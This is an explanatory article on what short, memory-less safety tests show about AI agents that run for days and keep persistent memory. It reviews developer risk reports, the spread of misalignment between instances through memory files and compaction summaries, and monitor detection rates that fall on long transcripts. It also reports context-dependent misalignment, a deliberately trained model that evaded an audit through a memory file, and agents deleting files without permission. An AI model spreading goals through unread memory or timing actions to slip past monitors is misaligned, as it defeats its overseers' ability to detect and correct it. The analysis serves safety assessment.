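# Persistent memory and multi-day runs in safety claims for AI agents

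## Safety claims, test episodes and agent memory

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. Developers test an agent before they release it and use the results to support claims about what it will not do. Most of these tests are short, and most start with an empty memory. Many agents now keep notes from one conversation to the next, and some work for days on a single job, so it matters how far the test results apply to agents used in these ways.

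Suppose a company tests a coding agent 300 times. Each test lasts an hour and starts with an empty memory and a clean copy of the same project. At the end of each test, the company checks for files that the agent deleted without permission, and it never finds any. The company then runs the agent for three days on a live project and gives it a memory file, where the agent records what it has learned and rereads its notes each morning. What can the company conclude from the tests about how the agent will behave on the third day?

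The 300 clean tests are good evidence about the first hour of the first day. Under those conditions, unauthorized deletions probably occur in fewer than one session in a hundred. The tests add up to 300 hours of observation, over four times the length of the deployment, but each test covered only the first hour of a run, and the agent never read a note from an earlier session. Extending the result to day three assumes that the length of the run and memory make too little difference to matter. That may well be true, but the tests did not examine it.

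### Safety cases and contracts

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a named harm above a stated rate under stated conditions. The conditions are the easiest part to leave out. For the coding agent, the harm is deletion without permission, the rate is one session in a hundred, and the conditions are that the agent works on that project for an hour, starting with an empty memory.

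Each of the 300 tests is an episode, meaning a test that starts from a fixed state and ends at a set point. The episodes are stateless, so nothing carries over from one to the next. A session is one continuous conversation or task between an agent and its user. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that researchers often confuse episodes with sessions, so "long-term" memory sometimes means memory beyond the episode and sometimes memory beyond the session.

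Developers know that a safety claim can't extend beyond what was tested. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models. The guide reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. That unit is sensible, but it also exposes a problem, because by the third day much of the coding agent's input is text that no tester wrote or saw.

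*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. The paper uses a format with three layers, with a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom, and an argument between them that explains why the evidence supports the claim. In the case it reviews, the claim was that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument was that causing such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of these. The evidence came from evaluations on proxy tasks.

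The reviewers raised several objections to the argument. For instance, they cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or also the software around it, including tools and long-term memory. Finally, they asked how long the case would stay valid, meaning how soon newer and more capable models would overtake it. That is a separate question from how long a single agent may work before the evidence no longer applies.

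Engineers who assemble systems from separately built parts have a stricter way to write down conditions. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A lists assumptions about a component's surroundings and G states what the component guarantees. The component satisfies the contract if, in every environment that meets A, its behavior meets G. For the coding agent, the developer and the company that deploys it might each sign one:

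- **Developer.** Assumes that every session ends within an hour and begins with an empty memory. Guarantees an unauthorized deletion in fewer than one session in a hundred.
- **Deployer.** Assumes that the agent accepts a forced stop. Guarantees that its software ends each session at 60 minutes and clears the memory directory.

The deployer guarantees exactly what the developer assumed, so the two contracts fit together and the deletion rate also applies to the customer. If the deployer then switches to three-day runs, the developer's assumption no longer holds, and anyone can identify that as the point of failure. The agent may still behave well, but nobody now guarantees that it will.

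The contract form fits language models imperfectly. It comes from fields where engineers can sometimes prove that a part behaves correctly in *every* environment meeting A. A developer with a language model can only sample some of those environments and estimate a rate, and has to guess which conditions to include in A. Still, listing the conditions separates situations that are easy to confuse. If the developer states a one-hour limit, the claim applies to runs within that limit and clearly stops applying when the deployer exceeds it. But if the developer publishes the deletion rate without mentioning run length or memory, a deployer who runs the agent for three days breaks no condition, and a customer cannot tell whether the rate still holds. This is an unassumed regime, a way of using the system that the safety claim neither covers nor rules out. Long-term memory had this status in the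 Gemini case, as far as Barrett and colleagues could establish.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and retains nothing afterwards. It becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness first sends the model its instructions and the task. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, such as to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back to the model, which makes its next request. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something stops it.

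The transcript therefore grows with every step, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When a run is about to exceed the window, the harness can replace older material with a summary, a process called compaction. From then on, the model works from the summary, which can omit a rule given in the first hour.

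The full record may survive elsewhere. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted agent service in which the harness runs apart from the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the agent's code executes) and a session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. An investigator can use such a log to reconstruct a whole run after an incident, but the log does not restore a lost instruction to the model's context.

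Chen and colleagues report that the harness limits how long a task an agent can complete more often than the model does, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. A test of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence about the same model in another, particularly if only one of the harnesses compacts or keeps memory.

### Forms of persistent memory

Persistent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. The simplest form is a folder of files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version that keeps memory in an ordinary file system, which the agent reads and edits with the same commands it uses for code. Several agents can share a store, each with its own access rights, and an audit log records the changes. A note that one agent writes to a shared store becomes input for another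 agent, which may be doing a different job for different people.

Files become unwieldy as they pile up, so designers have tried many alternatives. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these by how much they transform the original record. A linear log keeps events in order and drops the oldest when space runs out. A vector store converts each entry into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for entries with similar meanings. The system looks up the entries closest to the current request, sometimes giving extra weight to recent or important ones. Other systems use database tables, or graphs of people and things and the relations between them. Summaries transform the record further. An agent may review a finished job and store a lesson from it, or compare many similar jobs and store a general rule. The stored lesson is separate from the events behind it, which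 makes it easy to reuse but hard to check.

None of this alters the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Behavior can change all the same, and the formula that Luo and colleagues use for an agent's choice of action makes the reason plain. In slightly simplified notation:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | θ, I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

An agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on its weights, its standing instructions, the latest observation, and whatever the system retrieves from the memory store. Training fixes the weights and the developer or deployer fixes the instructions, but the memory store changes with use. Tests that all start with an empty memory store explore only a small region of the distribution.

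Take the coding agent again. On the first day a user tells it that last year's log files can go, and it notes: "fine to delete old files without asking." On the third day another user asks it to free up disk space. With an empty memory it might have asked which files to remove. With the note in front of it, it might simply remove them. The weights are identical in both cases, and so is the request. (Nor does the agent need a bad note for this to happen, since a correct one can go out of date. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign, because it can still match the current situation closely in meaning, and a search by meaning will keep bringing it up.)

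Memory can also make an agent safer, for instance by storing a prohibition that the user would otherwise have to repeat in every session. The formula shows that an agent's behavior can change even when its weights stay constant, but not whether the change makes the agent more or less safe.

### Context, memory and elapsed time

People call an agent "long-running" for different reasons. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how much a model can read at once (long context), whether information stays available across steps or sessions (long-term memory), and how many steps a task requires. These vary independently. A harness that summarizes aggressively can let a model complete a very long task with a small context window. A model with a very large window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences may never do a task longer than answering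 a question.

Elapsed time is also different from the time an agent spends running. Osmani's *Long-running Agents*, an engineer's account, distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity persists beyond any single task. The second kind may run only rarely. Cloudflare's developer documentation, *long running agents*, gives the example of an agent that is dormant 99 percent of the time while it waits for replies, human approvals that take hours or days, or alarms set months ahead. At that rate, an agent that exists for 90 days runs for less than one day in total.

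Always-on agents follow the same pattern. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), the agent sleeps until an event wakes it, works through the task, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep, repeating this cycle indefinitely. Each stretch of work can be brief, but the stored state keeps growing.

These differences determine which assumptions a safety claim depends on. Within a session, early instructions can get lost under later text or disappear in compaction. Between sessions, old notes can influence new work. As calendar time passes, files change owners, permissions expire, and people change their minds, even if the agent takes no steps. A one-hour cap on run length (how long an agent works without a reset, in steps, tokens or hours) would not remove a year of accumulated notes, and wiping the notes every night would not shorten a three-day run.

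### How long agents run, and how long the tests are

Most real use is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and found a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on a vendor's own data, timed whole Claude Code sessions and found a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

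According to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, and 1,000 agents finished it in about eight days. An earlier Anthropic model had taken 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Fable 5.2 did it in 30 hours, a figure that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also gives. It was faster because 1,000 agents worked in parallel, which also increased the number of agents whose behavior someone might need to check. The operating system project took about eight days, but no single agent necessarily ran that long. Runs of that length are no longer hypothetical, though, since OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) refers to models whose actions may unfold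 over hours, days or even weeks.

A better-known figure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks models can complete by the time a person would need. A model may finish the same task much faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported in November that the figure had reached about a human work week. When METR earlier put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five human hours, even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes, by Anthropic's count.

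Memory has become a product feature. The third-party documentation *Claude Managed Agents* says that memory entered public beta on Anthropic's hosted service on April 23, 2026, and that compaction is built in. In August, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a Wired report, described a mode that OpenAI was testing for its coding agent Codex but had not yet released. The agent would keep working until someone put it "to sleep" and would set itself follow-up tasks across sessions.

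Safety tests differ in what they count as one test. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's main broad test of model alignment, reports 2,300 investigation sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model, the investigator, writes the target model's instructions, simulates the user and the tool results, and can rewind or restart the conversation at any time. Another model scores what the target did. This method covers many situations efficiently, partly because the investigator can restart, but restarting also discards the history that a single agent would otherwise build up.

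In *Transect*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyze a long evaluation of AI research skills, which produced almost 13 million tokens. They built software to follow it because transcripts now run to hundreds of pages and evaluators can reliably infer less and less from them. Longer safety tests are therefore hard to interpret as well as expensive to run. OpenAI nonetheless recommends that evaluations match the run lengths of real deployment.

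Since the median turn lasts under a minute, short tests resemble most of what agents do in length, but less so in starting state. A one-minute session that starts with six months of notes would fit easily within any time limit a tester might choose, but an evaluation that always starts with an empty memory doesn't test anything like it.

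## What developers' risk reports assume about memory and run length

A risk report is a developer's estimate of how much harm its AI models could cause, with the reasoning behind the estimate. That reasoning may depend on memory or run length even if the report mentions neither. A reader can check by asking whether each step of the argument would hold for an agent that keeps notes or works for days.

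Anthropic's 2026 reports suit this kind of reading because they argue explicitly about whether trouble in one session could reach others. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers the model Claude Opus 4.6 and dates from February. In it the company rates the risk of a catastrophe that stems largely from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low but not negligible." (A model is misaligned, roughly, to the extent that it acts on aims its developer would reject.)

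Anthropic considers two forms of the problem. A model might pursue a dangerous goal consistently across many situations, or it might behave well in almost all situations and take on a dangerous goal only in a few unusual ones, which Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considers its case against the context-dependent form somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which scenarios the testers chose. That form also matters most for memory and long runs, since six months of notes or a three-day transcript is itself an unusual situation.

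### The propagation argument

Suppose that one instance of the model (one running copy) comes across text that triggers misaligned behavior. Anthropic argues that this is unlikely to grow into a catastrophe, for these reasons:

1. The instance very probably lacks the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, so it would have to spread its new aims to other sessions.
2. It could do that only through channels such as shared code, internal messages or posts that it asks users to make. These carry plain text, and automated monitors or employees read them.
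3. If a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it.
4. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so staff could probably stop the spread in time.
5. The first attempt to spread might also fail, or might cause erratic behavior that people notice.

This is a reasonable argument about a large outbreak inside a company that monitors its own systems. Anthropic makes it conditional on the deployment having safeguards similar to its own, an assumption many customers would not meet. For outside users, Anthropic had no sabotage monitoring beyond the ordinary ways to report a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from the same month, has a section with the same title as the one that makes this argument.

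The argument is less convincing for compaction. Anthropic writes that the same constraints limit what can pass from one context window to the next within a long session, for example through Claude Code's compaction feature. But all its examples of channels carry information between sessions, such as shared code and internal messages, which colleagues review or read in the course of their work. A compaction summary passes from the model back to the model, and Anthropic doesn't identify anyone who would routinely read it.

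Memory files raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's examples don't mention them, though the list ends with "etc." and may include them. An agent's notes to itself are text that someone could read, but whether anyone does depends on the deployment. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal to do a task spread among several agents through a shared notebook. The automated scores looked normal, and no one noticed until a person read the notebook three days later. This fits Anthropic's prediction that someone will see the text within days, but a coding agent could delete many files in three days.

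Many of the problems memory can cause are too small for this argument to cover. The coding agent's note, "fine to delete old files without asking," is one line long and looks like an ordinary user preference. It can do damage even if only one agent rereads it each morning and it never reaches hundreds of instances. Anthropic was writing about catastrophes and had no reason to cover such a case, so a customer should not assume that the report's "very low" risk applies to the note.

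### What changed between February and April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model that Anthropic used heavily inside the company and gave to only a small set of customers. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." It kept most of the propagation argument but changed several parts, mostly to make it more cautious.

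In February, Anthropic said that a single instance very probably lacked the means to do catastrophic harm before its context window ran out. It dropped that claim in its April report on Mythos Preview. There it writes that the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its risk scenarios, and that limited access alone is not enough to rule out any scenario. The April argument therefore relies more heavily on someone noticing such actions.

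Anthropic is also more careful about how much it would notice. It changed "plain-text channels" to "text channels" and added that even text might be impossible to interpret, or that models might discover channels nobody monitors. It considers this remaining risk low because Mythos Preview does not seem to encode its reasoning during training, and recent models often struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor couldn't read. This evidence concerns deliberate concealment and does not address misleading notes written in plain English.

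The April conclusion about timing is also narrower. In February, Anthropic argued that staff could probably stop the spread "before it was too late," since most catastrophes would take days to become irreversible. In April, it says detection limits the risk from attacks that take days and from those whose damage is recoverable, so the argument offers little against a fast attack with permanent effects. The company also discusses spread through agents talking to each other on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. It rates this risk as low for Mythos Preview partly because few people outside the company had access to the model, and a wide release would remove that reason.

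Another change, outside the propagation section, may matter more for memory. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations." The April update excludes "honest mistakes." An agent that follows a stored permission after it has expired is usually making an honest mistake. The February report could cover such a mistake in a high-stakes situation, but the April rating does not.

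### The assumption that use stays the same

Auditors cannot try every situation, so Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model for real work before release. It treats this monitoring as a second source of evidence against context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues that this internal use probably includes opportunities for each kind of harm it is worried about. It says the remaining risk comes from changes in how staff use the model, such as extensive use of a new internal scaffold (or harness) that brings out behavior nobody has seen before.

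The same update reports that Anthropic's alignment audit missed the bad behavior of a test model deliberately trained to misbehave. The behavior appeared only after repeated use with one memory file. Anthropic says its audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind. Its monitoring did detect the behavior, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data behind it. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its existing view that audits may overlook behavior that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. It adds that this property would not lead a real model to cause harm unless internal use changed.

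I would be wrong to treat one deliberately built model as a sign that ordinary models behave this way.

The exercise suggests that a clean audit is weak evidence about behavior that depends on a history of use. According to Anthropic's analysis, context-dependent misalignment could lead to coordinated action across sessions only if the misaligned behavior could "exert significant control over the inputs seen in future contexts," or if the same triggers turned up in many similar situations. Persistent memory matters here because it gives an agent some control over its future inputs by design.

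Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues, from a recent incident, that when one instance becomes misaligned in context, others are likely to follow. If many instances meet the same situation at once, they could all become misaligned without using memory or exchanging messages, so an employee would have no text between them to find.

So the April rating assumes that use inside Anthropic will stay much as it was. Anthropic deserves credit for stating this assumption, but it would be hard to enforce because it doesn't specify how many sessions may share a memory file, or how different a new harness must be before the company should repeat its assessment. Long runs are probably better covered than memory, because Anthropic says that staff often used Mythos Preview for "hour-long or day-long tasks," but that phrase could refer to how long the model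 worked or to how long a person would have needed.

Anthropic had also begun to test agents that start with existing history. Its auditing software can now open a Claude Code session preloaded with a real user's session, sometimes with a copy of a real internal codebase. This is a direct way to examine an aged state, meaning the context and memory an agent has after long use. However, Anthropic had not measured how much realism the method added and largely did not rely on it.

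### Monitoring long transcripts

The argument depends on someone noticing, so it relies heavily on the monitors. Anthropic's April update describes two, both Claude models that read records of internal use after the fact. The first reads only what the agent wrote. The second also reads the prompt, where a stored note would appear when a later session loads it. For the most common harnesses, the second monitor reads a quarter of the requests in which the agent takes an action. For other internal traffic that involves tools, it reads 0.2 percent, plus anything the first monitor flags.

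The monitor is more likely to read at least one request in a longer session. If Anthropic samples each request independently, the chance is 94 percent for a session with ten requests in a common harness (1 − 0.75¹⁰), but only 18 percent for a session with 100 requests in an uncommon one (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). A new harness would presumably be uncommon at first, so the change in use that Anthropic identifies as a remaining risk could also reduce the chance that this monitor reads the notes involved.

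Anthropic tested whether a monitor is more likely to miss problems in longer transcripts by adding 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text to transcripts that the monitor should flag. The table shows the share of these transcripts that each version of the monitor caught.

| Transcripts | Earlier monitor, without written reasoning | Current monitor, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal set, 200,000 tokens added before | 81% | 87% |
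| Internal set, 400,000 tokens added | 77% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, nothing added | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 200,000 tokens added before | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 200,000 added before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

On Anthropic's internal set, doubling the added text made little or no difference. On MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases that Anthropic ran three times each, adding 200,000 tokens of harmless history before the suspicious part lowered detection by more than 20 percentage points for both monitors. Adding another 200,000 tokens after it made them miss most cases. Anthropic considers this second test less like its real system, where the monitor runs many times during a transcript and so can read the suspicious part soon after it happens. The fall from 87 to 63 percent with only the earlier history added is harder to dismiss, because any misbehavior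 late in a long run follows a long history.

Even 400,000 tokens is only about 3 percent as long as the research evaluation that Pilditch and colleagues analyzed. More importantly, these results are about the monitor, and tests with harmless filler don't show whether an agent behaves differently after 400,000 tokens of its own work.

Anthropic tested whether the model could keep a secret through long conversations. Testers gave it a password and told it never to reveal it, and another model tried to extract the password over many turns. None of the recent Claude models could keep the password reliably. Anthropic treats this as part of its evidence that a misaligned model would struggle to hide its aims. The test also shows that a standing instruction can fail during a long conversation, though length may not be the only cause, since the other model was trying to break the instruction.

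The company also expects detection because a misaligned model would probably act more than once. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and takes each with probability p. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 37 percent as n grows. The rest of the time, the model either never acts or gives the monitors at least two chances to catch it.

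This calculation treats the decisions as roughly independent, which is natural if sessions are stateless. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that alter the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. Persistent memory links sessions more generally, since what an agent records in one session can influence what it does in the next. This might lead to more attempts and make detection easier, or it might lead to fewer attempts, and we can't tell which from the formula.

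### Redwood Research's objection

In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, objects to how developers use pre-deployment tests. It argues that risk reports implicitly treat a model's motivations at the start of deployment as representative of the whole deployment. A model might begin with largely benign motivations, adopt a dangerous goal in a rare situation during deployment, and spread that goal through shared code, memory files or other common context.

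Safety researchers have worried for longer about a model that is misaligned from the start and has to hide this from its auditors, which is difficult. In Redwood's scenario, the model has nothing to hide during the audit because the dangerous goal does not exist yet. Redwood also argues that ambitious long-term goals tend to spread, because an instance that has one gains from recruiting others to work on it. It considers this the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile to their developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning.

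Redwood judges the Mythos report the best of those it reviewed and largely agrees with its analysis of spread, but criticizes the later sections, including the overall assessment of risk, for never referring back to that analysis. Redwood also presents the Mythos report as the only one to discuss spread explicitly, overlooking the February report on Opus 4.6. That report contains most of the same section, and Anthropic uses the idea later in it to argue that rare failures would be unlikely to spread without becoming obvious.

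Redwood considers two replies that a developer might give once models become better at stealth and planning. One, an argument from continuity, is that earlier deployments showed no attempts to spread misalignment, so a similar deployment of a somewhat better model probably won't show any either. Redwood finds this somewhat reasonable if the earlier deployments were representative, but thinks that rising capabilities weaken it and doubts that the record will stay clean. Memory also weakens the argument, because giving an existing model a persistent store changes the deployment, and a clean record without the store is poor evidence about how the same model will behave with it.

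The other reply is that a model doesn't plan when to become misaligned, so its first attempts to spread would often come at bad moments and get caught. Redwood answers that a misaligned model without a good opportunity might simply not try, in which case the attempts would mostly come when they were likely to succeed. It grants that a model whose goals end with its current task might take more risks, since it can't wait for a better opportunity. There is little evidence so far on how models with such goals behave in practice, so it is unclear which view is closer to the truth. Redwood's more modest request, which doesn't depend on the answer, is that Anthropic discuss in its overall assessment whether a model's motivations stay stable, and that it add spread between instances as a separate risk pathway.

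### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next company-wide report covers events up to July 15, 2026. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it includes Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2," which Anthropic does not plan to release. The report lists eight risk pathways, which do not include spread between instances. The closest is a "persistent rogue internal deployment," in which a misaligned model keeps running undetected inside Anthropic's systems.

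*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the report's argument, describes how Anthropic now divides the risk. The total is a sum over types of misalignment, and each type contributes the product of three quantities:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This formula covers long runs, since harm on the tenth day counts as much as harm in the first minute, but the evidence behind each estimate may not come from runs that long. According to the summary, Anthropic considers it highly unlikely that a model would misbehave across a broad range of situations in deployment without having shown the same kind of behavior in training. It makes similar arguments, with less confidence, about context-dependent misalignment. None of the summary's eight headline claims addresses whether behavior stays stable the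 longer an agent operates, although the full report may well discuss this.

Anthropic still argues, in more general terms, that someone would notice a misaligned model. It says such a model would probably make several attempts at harm, many of them where monitors are watching, that the monitors would detect at least one, and that staff would then contain the damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), doubts that the company would notice, and points out that it discovered only in a large retrospective review that models had used unintended internet access during an evaluation. He also questions how reassuring the word "context-dependent" is, since the context might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

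Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low." In a later system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It does not cite memory or run length as a reason.

### Other developers' documents

Redwood also looked at OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark, and found no explicit discussion of misalignment spreading during deployment in any of them. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, whose documents may differ.

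| Document | What the developer tested | What it assumed | What it left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, February | Simulated scenarios and pilot use | Spread leaves text that someone reads within days | How much memory or run length the propagation argument allows |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April | Audits, internal use, a memory-file exercise, monitors on lengthened transcripts | Internal use stays similar | How much change in use would require a new assessment |
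| Anthropic, August, as summarized in *making sense of the misalignment risk model* | Alignment assessments and monitored internal use | Misaligned models make several attempts, and monitors catch at least one | Stability over a deployment, at least among the headline claims |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, according to Redwood Research | Monitoring and other matters relevant to loss of control | No explicit position on spread | Spread during deployment |
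| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1, according to Redwood Research | No substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk | No explicit position on spread | Spread during deployment, though a separate Google DeepMind paper discusses "goal drift" |
| Meta, Muse Spark, according to Redwood Research | Several kinds of evidence, combined into an overall assessment of loss of control | No explicit position on spread | Spread during deployment |

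The last three rows cover less than a customer with a long-running agent would want to know, because Redwood was looking for discussion of spread. A developer could leave out that discussion and still report tests that ran for days or started with a full memory, or could discuss spread at length without stating the starting memory, run length or number of sessions in its tests.

A developer may have run such a test even if its published documents don't mention one. Companies keep some results private, and Anthropic removes passages from its public reports that its own staff and some outside reviewers can read. Failures may also be missing from the public record. METR collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions, and it warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

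## What short tests can prove about long runs

Short tests provide only limited evidence about a long run, even if a developer publishes every test and every result is clean. The coding agent has passed 300 one-hour tests and now has a three-day job. We can use arithmetic to work out part of what those tests show about the job.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the agent deletes a file without permission in any one hour. If N one-hour tests are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. This probability falls as p grows, reaching 5 percent at p ≈ 3/N. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) Statisticians call this value of p the 95 percent upper bound, because at any higher rate a clean series would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

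After 300 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent an hour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the underlying result in 1983 and gives 299 as the exact number of tests needed for a 1 percent bound.

At a rate of 1 percent an hour, the chance of at least one unauthorized deletion in 72 hours is 1 − 0.99⁷² = 51.5 percent. The agent's true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but an agent that fails in half of its three-day runs would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, so the tests barely rule out a higher failure rate. To bound the risk over the whole run at 1 percent, the developer needs an hourly bound of about 0.014 percent, which takes about 21,500 hours of testing without an unauthorized deletion. One agent would need almost two and a half years to complete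 those hours, but a company that can run 300 agents at once could do it in three days.

Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether. In deciding whether a harm rate is 1 percent or half of that, 520 clean trials provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. But for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by a factor of two. Clean tests can therefore support a claim about accidental deletions, but even long ones are weak support for a claim about rare catastrophes.

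### Rising and falling hazard rates

The step from one hour to 72 assumed that the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure in the next hour, given none so far. If it stays at h, n runs of L hours each are all clean with probability e^(−hnL), which depends only on the total number of hours, nL. Four clean three-day runs, or 288 hours, then provide the same evidence as 288 clean one-hour tests.

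The four long runs also bound the failure rate without any assumption about how the hazard changes during a run, because they covered all 72 hours. If each run counts as a single trial, four clean trials bound the failure rate per run at 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53 percent, which is almost the same figure as the 300 short tests gave. However, a tester can try 300 projects in 300 short tests and only four in four long runs, so a tester who worries more about unusual projects than about late failures might reasonably prefer the short tests.

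If the hazard changes as a run goes on, one-hour tests can be badly misleading. The table compares three agents that all start with a hazard of h₀ = 0.00014 per hour.

| Hazard after t hours | Failure in the first hour | 72-hour failure rate predicted from one-hour tests | True 72-hour failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, h₀ | 0.0140% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rising, h₀(1 + t/10) | 0.0147% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
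| Falling, h₀/(1 + t/10) | 0.0133% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

In the rising case, the accumulated hazard is h₀(72 + 72²/20) = 0.046, which gives a failure rate of 4.5 percent. About half of that hazard accumulates on the third day. In the first hour, the three agents are almost indistinguishable. A tester would need roughly ten million one-hour tests to tell the rising agent from the constant one, and would still have to assume that the trend continued. In 65 three-day runs, the rising agent would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once.

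The later hours of a run could plausibly be riskier or safer than the early ones. An early mistake can stay in the transcript and mislead later steps, and if the harness first compacts the context after five hours, no one-hour test includes a compaction. But an agent may also become familiar with a project as it works, or do its riskiest work during setup. Short tests don't show which effect is larger.

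### Ord's half-life model

The best-known attempt to predict long runs from short tests uses data on whether agents complete tasks, not whether they cause harm. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reanalyzed METR's results on 170 tasks and found that a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, fit them about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For 99 percent reliability, tasks must be about 1/70 as long as the half-life.

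Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts 80 percent success on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ). The hazard falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and 0.37 for humans. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be for 99 percent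 success. He called those horizons "deeply uncertain." METR had also written in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95 percent.

Such a curve can show a falling hazard even when the hazard within every task is constant, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a 20 percent chance of failure every hour, and half are easy, with a 1 percent chance. In the first hour, 10.5 percent of runs fail. Among runs that survive ten hours, only 3 percent fail in the next, because most runs on hard tasks have already failed.

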